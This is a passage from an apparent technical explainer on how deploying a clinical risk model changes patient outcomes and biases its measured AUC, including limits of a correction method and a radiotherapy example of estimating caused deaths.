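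Ansari and colleagues argue that hidden differences between patients matter little when capacity is limited. If the intensive-care unit is always full, the model can't increase the number of admissions, and the errors before and after launch cancel. But the errors cancel only if they are equal, and a model that changes which patients get the beds may also change how those patients differ from the others, making the errors unequal.

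So far, the method handles only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient. It also fails if doctors respond to the absence of an alert, for example by giving less care to patients with low predicted risk.

The quantity e is useful even to a hospital that isn't correcting the AUC, because it estimates how many events the model causes or prevents. In the radiotherapy example, treating everyone lowered the overall risk of death by 10 percentage points, while treating only slow-growing tumours doesn't lower it at all. For deaths, e is therefore 0 − (−0.10) = +0.10, or 20 extra deaths among the 200 patients.
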